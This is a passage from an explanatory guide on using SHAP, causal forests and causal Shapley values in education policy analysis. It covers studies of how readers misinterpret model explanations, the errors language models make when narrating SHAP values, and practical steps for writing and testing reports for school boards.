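In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, Han (2026) trained a boosted tree model on 83,359 US census tracts (small areas that the Census Bureau uses) to predict how far each falls below the national median for broadband subscriptions. The 10% of tracts with the largest predicted gaps contained 38.0% of the country's total gap, compared with 35.2% for the 10% with the lowest incomes. Choosing tracts at random would capture about 20% of the gap, and choosing them perfectly would capture 49.8%.

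The gain over using income alone is small, and it comes from the model's predictions, not from SHAP. The census already measures subscriptions in each tract, so officials could also rank tracts by the actual figures. Han answers that SHAP shows which factors are associated with each gap. In some tracts, these were mostly income and education, which suggests looking into subsidies and digital skills training. In others, they were rurality and age, which suggests new infrastructure. Han says only pilots or quasi-experiments, such as cut-off designs, could show whether these programs would work.

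The defense is sound as long as officials treat the results as leads. The groups of tracts are uncertain, since a different clustering method sorted them quite differently. If a SHAP chart shows that unpaid tuition is a strong predictor of dropout, a university might test a small hardship fund. If the lead is wrong, the university loses only the cost of the test. A screening model can also miss policies that would work. Smaller classes might help everyone, but if every class in a district's data is the same size, class size will have a SHAP value of zero.

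Students and staff can help check a lead before anyone pays for a trial. Talamás-Carvajal and colleagues asked 34 mentors and tutors which factors mattered more for students in the support program than for others. The answers matched the SHAP analysis for four of six factors. This agreement makes a lead more plausible, but mentors and tutors see the same associations that the model uses, so both may be wrong in the same way.

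### Causal forests

An experiment usually gives one average effect, but a ministry may also want to know who benefits most. A causal forest estimates how the effect of a program varies from student to student. *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* describes the method, which for scholarships would work roughly as follows:

1. Train one random forest to predict who gets a scholarship and another to predict who drops out, both from students' background. Make each student's predictions using only trees that didn't train on that student.
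2. Subtract the predictions from what actually happened. A student with a 70% chance of a scholarship who got one has a remainder of +0.3, and a student with a 20% risk of dropout who stayed has −0.2. This removes the part of both that background explains.
3. Grow a third forest on the remainders, choosing splits that separate students for whom scholarships seem to make more difference from those for whom they make less.
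4. To estimate the effect for one student, average over the students who most often share a leaf with that student, adjusting for each one's chance of a scholarship.

Despite its name, a causal forest doesn't discover causes. Like matching, it assumes that the predictors include every common cause of the program and the outcome, unless the program was randomized. It also assumes that one student's scholarship doesn't affect another student. In the example of the school with trouble at home, a causal forest would wrongly estimate that absence raises the risk of dropout by 21 points, as a simple comparison does. Its estimates will also be wrong if the analyst includes grades earned after the award, which economists call a "bad control".

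An analyst cannot check an estimate of a scholarship's effect the way they can check a prediction. If a model predicts that a student will drop out, the analyst can later see whether the student graduated. But nobody sees the same student both with and without a scholarship, so no test set contains the true effect.

The paper applied a causal forest to a hypothetical rise in Australia's school leaving age. It found that tools built to explain predictions were poorly suited to the forest, and that replacing it with a model simple enough to read increased the error unacceptably. The method uses two forests to adjust for confounding and a third to estimate effects. A SHAP chart of the third could show which students have larger estimated effects, but not whether the first two had removed the confounding. The paper found only one case of a government using causal machine learning, in which the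 Australian Capital Territory's education authority worked with academics to estimate how students' wellbeing affects their later results.

### Causal Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to include causal relationships between predictors in the Shapley formula. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines the payoff of a group of predictors as the average prediction if someone set those predictors to the student's values and everything they affect changed as a result. Interventional SHAP instead leaves the other predictors as they are.

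In the district where family income determines a school's poverty band, setting a student's income to "low" would also move the student to a high-poverty school, but changing the band would not affect income. For a low-income student, income gets 10 points and the band gets 0 if the model uses only income, while each gets 5 if the model uses only the band. For the second model, interventional SHAP would give all 10 points to the band, even though low income put the student in a high-poverty school.

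These values still explain a model's prediction. In the school with trouble at home, absence would keep its +16 points, because changing a student's attendance does change the prediction. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, define the payoff in terms of the actual outcome *Y* instead:

$$v(S) = E\left[Y \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the predictors in *S* to the student's values, regardless of what would normally cause them. To calculate the result without an experiment, the analyst needs a correct diagram of what causes what. The data must also be sufficient to work out the effects, which they aren't when an unrecorded cause, such as trouble at home, affects both absence and dropout. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check each predictor separately, so an analyst can find out whether the data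 are sufficient before fitting anything.

Even with a correct causal diagram, a causal Shapley value is a share of the gap between a student's risk and the average risk, not the effect of a policy. In the earlier school, poverty leads to absence, absence leads to dropout, and 22% of students drop out. A student who is poor and often absent has a 40% risk, with causal Shapley values of +15 points for absence and +3 for poverty. If the school got this student to attend regularly, the risk would fall to 10%, a drop of 30 points, which is twice the Shapley value for absence.

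## Presenting the results to non-technical readers

A school board can misread a report even when the analysis is correct. Researchers have shown SHAP charts to teachers, lawyers, doctors and members of the public, but most asked only whether readers felt they understood the charts, and fewer tested whether readers could answer questions about them.

### Can readers answer questions about a model?

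In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested 168 people in the United States who worked in primary or secondary education. The models predicted which Portuguese high school students would fail, so that a school could tutor the quarter most at risk.

Each participant worked with two of four systems: a random forest on its own, a random forest with SHAP charts, a decision tree with its diagram, or a linear regression with its formula. For each system, they had to predict how it would classify a particular student, name its most important predictor, and then rate how well they understood it.

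Overall, participants did about as well with the forest as with the simpler models. Their predictions of a model's output were most accurate for the forest shown without SHAP charts. But the charts helped them name the most important predictor, because the longest bar for one student nearly always belonged to the predictor that mattered most overall. Judging overall importance from one student's chart would not work for a model whose top predictor varies from student to student.

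| System | Responses | Rated the system confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 69 | 20% |
| Decision tree with diagram | 83 | 27% |
| Random forest with SHAP charts | 91 | 38% |
| Linear regression with formula | 77 | 53% |

Participants who found a system confusing were much worse at predicting its output, except when the system was the forest alone. Bell and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But participants rated each system after doing the tasks, so some may have called it confusing because they had struggled.

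Participants were worst at naming the most important predictor when they used the decision tree, because many picked the one at the top of the diagram. The order of the splits is arbitrary in the invented school, so these readers would draw opposite conclusions from two equivalent trees. The study is a limited guide for schools because its participants weren't making decisions about real students and saw no odds ratios.

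In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked at what readers do when a chart doesn't contain the answer they want. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a chart of changes that would reverse the decision, and a curve showing how the score varied with one predictor.

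Participants mostly correctly read what each chart showed. When they wanted information that a chart didn't show, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, some judged a predictor's importance from the shape of a curve. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake.

The researchers then built a chatbot that explained which conclusions the current chart could not support before offering a more suitable chart. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize unsupported conclusions. A report should therefore state a chart's limits beside it, since adding a second chart may not help.

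### Feeling informed

Readers can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones, and in which people given SHAP or LIME explanations made less accurate decisions than people given only the raw data. Studies that rely on satisfaction ratings therefore need careful reading.

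In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on European data protection law to judge explanations of a refused loan. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found the SHAP chart for the whole model unhelpful, partly because it contained nothing about the customer. One worried that it would mislead customers into thinking that moving money from savings to checking would improve their chances of getting a loan.

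The experts' opinions of the SHAP chart for a single customer ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". They were evenly split on whether a customer could use it to contest the decision, and several wanted plain text. They were judging how well the charts would suit an average customer, and nobody tested whether the experts had read the charts correctly.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten novices and ten machine learning experts used software that trains and explains models without programming. Sixteen of the 20 produced and analyzed a SHAP explanation for one case. This task combined operating the software with reading the chart, so the result doesn't show how many understood the chart. Novices rated the explanations somewhat higher than experts did, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082).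 Experts complained more often of missing detail.

In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) found that adding written text to a chart raised people's ratings of how well they understood. They showed five laypeople and two doctors explanations of a model that predicts liver disease, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about their understanding.

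| Explanation | Laypeople (5) | Doctors (2) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text from ChatGPT | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with text adapted to the topic and reader | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The laypeople's first score averages four statements and the other two average five, because the statement about combining text and pictures didn't apply to a chart alone. On the four shared statements, the scores still rise, from 1.55 to 2.5 to 3.2. The laypeople's confidence that they had understood the model rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but the researchers didn't test whether that confidence was justified. With five people, the results can at most suggest a direction.

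In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues, 2025), 61 respondents rated a chatbot's text about battery health as clearer than a SHAP waterfall plot. But everyone saw the plot first and the researchers' own chatbot last, after two explanations based on the same values.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) found that five explanation methods gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models of performance in online courses. In interviews about LIME, SHAP and a third kind of explanation, 26 university professors saw strong practical value in the explanations but disagreed about which to trust. In a separate study, 56 teachers rated explanations that combined charts and text.

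None of these studies tested ministry staff, district leaders or school board members. Bell and colleagues came closest, but a teacher predicting a model's output for one student is doing a different job from an official setting a budget. A ministry could fill part of this gap by testing its own readers before it publishes.

### Letting a language model write the text

Readers prefer text, so analysts may want to give SHAP values to a language model and publish its output. This is riskier the more the language model has to infer.

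In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a ranking of the predictors behind a loan decision and asked them to return it as a list. The researchers found one error in 3,000 runs, a change from "past 2 years" to "past 2 months".

The results were much worse when the language models had to guess the ranking from the applicant's data. For an XGBoost model, on average between 10% and 38% of their top four predictors were also in SHAP's top four, depending on the language model and whether it had worked examples. Picking four of the 24 predictors at random would match 17% on average. Analysts should therefore supply the SHAP values whenever they ask a language model to explain another model's prediction.

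A language model that is given SHAP values can still describe them incorrectly. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models that turned SHAP values into written reasons for a decision. The two small models got the direction of an effect right only 71% to 76% of the time. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, were the most faithful to the values, and newer models may do better.

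In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Many errors in one German credit dataset involved values that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favor, such as having no checking account. Such values are more common in some groups than in others, so those groups get wrong explanations more often.

Errors of this kind could do particular harm in education, where an effect in an unexpected direction can be a sign of a problem. In the Bangladesh dropout study, the strange effect of "completed grade" was the clue that the predictor recorded the outcome, and text that reversed the effect to match expectations would have hidden that clue.

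Generated text can also add causes that SHAP values cannot show. In a sample from Dwiyanti and colleagues, the text on one patient mentions alcohol as a possible reason for a high enzyme level. A similar sentence in a school report might blame a student's absences on the parents.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. A second language model reads the draft and extracts each predictor's rank, direction and value. The system then compares these with the SHAP table and returns any mismatches for correction. This would catch a reversed direction but not an invented cause. A fixed template that a program fills with numbers is safer for a report that uses the same few sentences for every student or school.

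### Six steps for writing the report

Technical staff often write for other technical staff. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 people on a graduate course in software and machine learning to explain an eye-disease screening tool to its users, such as nurses and patients. Most wrote explanations that these readers would struggle to understand. Enforcing a transparency policy made the explanations comply better on paper but hardly improved them. An analyst should therefore ask a counselor or school clerk to read the draft, and follow these steps:

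1. **Lead with the decision.** The first sentence should name what the reader has to decide, such as who gets the school's 60 counseling places. The type of model and its accuracy can come later.

2. **Give risks as counts out of 100.** "50 of every 100 students, compared with 10 of every 100" gives the starting risk and the difference together, and a reader can subtract one from the other. None of the studies above compared counts with percentages or odds ratios, so the case for this step rests on the arithmetic and on how often people misread odds ratios as risk ratios.

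3. **Show subgroups where the result differs.** For the invented school, that means separate figures for poor students and for everyone else. The report should also give the number of students in each group.

4. **Name the comparison group.** A student with a 50% risk is 30 points above the school average but 40 points above poor students who attend regularly. "Higher risk" means little until the reader knows which comparison the report is making.

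5. **Show the uncertainty in the same units.** If 50 of 100 students in a group dropped out, the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 60 in 100. For 10 of 100, it runs from about 6 to 17. These ranges cover only chance, so they don't allow for confounding or a change in the student body.

6. **Say what the result does not show, next to the number.** Readers who don't find a limit stated there may fill the gap themselves, as the participants in *Explanation Navigator* did. For the same reason, a warning in an appendix is probably too late.

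Nahar and colleagues also report that people affected by a model tend to care less about technical detail than about whether an organization is using a model, what data the model uses and whether outsiders have checked it. One or two sentences can cover these three points.

### Rewriting an odds ratio

A report on the invented school might contain this sentence:

> Frequent absence makes students 4.2 times more likely to drop out (OR = 4.2, p < 0.001).

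The 4.2 is the odds ratio from the logistic regression without a product term, which fits neither poor students nor the others, and the sentence treats it as a ratio of risks. "Makes" claims a cause, and the sentence gives no starting risk. A better version would be:

> The board has to decide who gets 60 counseling places. Last year, 50 in 100 students in poverty who were often absent dropped out, compared with 10 in 100 students in poverty who attended regularly. These groups are small, so the usual rates could be anywhere from 40 to 60 in 100 for the often-absent students and from 6 to 17 in 100 for the regular attenders. Among students not in poverty, 10 in 100 dropped out, whether or not they were often absent. These figures do not show whether counseling or better attendance would keep students in school.

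This is much longer, but a board member can use it without knowing what odds are. The odds ratios can go in a technical table for other analysts.

### Rewriting a SHAP bar

A waterfall plot for a student who is both poor and often absent might have a bar with this label:

> Frequent absence: +15%

The label doesn't give the average from which the 15 counts. The percent sign could mean 15 percentage points or 15% of some other risk. A counselor may also conclude that better attendance would take 15 points off the student's risk, although the model's own estimate would fall by 40. A counselor would be better served by a short paragraph:

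> The model estimates that 50 in 100 students like this one will drop out, compared with 20 in 100 across the school. The estimate is high because the student is both in poverty and often absent. For students with only one of these, the estimate is 10 in 100. The model does not show why this student misses class or what would help, so you would need to ask.

An auditor may still need the SHAP bar for absence. Its caption could read: "The student's estimated risk is 30 points above the school average, and this method attributes 15 of those points to absence. The 15 points are not an estimate of how much better attendance would lower the risk."

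A report to a counselor about a student who is often absent but not poor should leave out the bar for absence, because absence does not change that student's estimate.

### Three questions to test a draft

Before publishing, the analyst can give the draft to a few people from its intended audience and ask them three multiple-choice questions, the third of which can't be answered from the report. All three should include "the report doesn't show this" as an option, because including it only in the third would give away the answer.

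1. *Of 100 students in poverty who are often absent, about how many does the model expect to drop out?* The answer is 50. A reader who gets this wrong has not found or understood the main figure.

2. *Two students are not in poverty. One is often absent and the other attends regularly. Which of them does the model give the higher risk?* Neither, because both have a risk of 10 in 100. A reader who picks the absent student has missed the difference between subgroups.

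3. *If the school got 100 students who are in poverty and often absent to attend regularly, how many fewer would drop out?* The report doesn't show this. A reader who answers 40 has taken a comparison between groups for the effect of attendance, and one who answers 15 has probably taken it from the SHAP bar.

Testing the report on five readers is enough to find the common mistakes. If half of all readers would make a mistake, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five makes it. If one reader in five would make it, the chance is 67%. The analyst should also ask the five how clear they found the report, because readers who call it very clear but answer incorrectly are the most likely to act on the mistake.

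### Starting with a simple model

A district could avoid some of these difficulties by using a model simple enough to explain directly. This may reduce accuracy, depending on the data. Bell and colleagues measured overall accuracy and precision in the top quarter, which is the share of the highest-ranked 25% of cases that had the outcome. In the education data, this is the share of students offered tutoring who would otherwise fail.

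| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

For the students, logistic regression did almost as well as XGBoost, while the decision tree was clearly worse. For the houses, where the task was to find those worth at least $645,000, the models had similar accuracy but XGBoost had much better precision. If a dropout model showed the same gap in precision, a school with room to help 60 students would reach 51 who needed help using XGBoost, compared with 45 using logistic regression.

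The education result is weaker than it looks because the counts of absences and failed courses included the year the models were predicting. Predictors that reveal much of the outcome can make good and mediocre models look alike, though Bell and colleagues consider this leakage harmless because it helped every model.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether explainable models are as accurate as black boxes. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a comparison in which a more explainable model was as accurate as a black box on almost 70% of nearly 100 benchmark datasets. Geng and colleagues found a large gap in their loan data. XGBoost scored 0.38 and logistic regression 0.27 on a measure of how well a model identifies borrowers who default, where random guessing would score 0.14.

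Simple models are not always easier to understand. In Bell's study, school staff rated the linear regression formula confusing in more than half of their responses. The main advantage of a simple model is that the analyst has less to get wrong. With logistic regression, the analyst does not have to choose background data or a SHAP version, and a parent or auditor can recalculate a student's risk by hand. The analyst still has to convert the odds ratios into probabilities.

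It therefore seems best to fit a logistic regression first, with a few product terms that school staff think plausible, and then compare it with XGBoost on new students, using the number of support places the school has. If XGBoost would reach several more students who need help, the extra work of explaining it may be worthwhile. It probably isn't at Portalegre, where XGBoost was barely more accurate.
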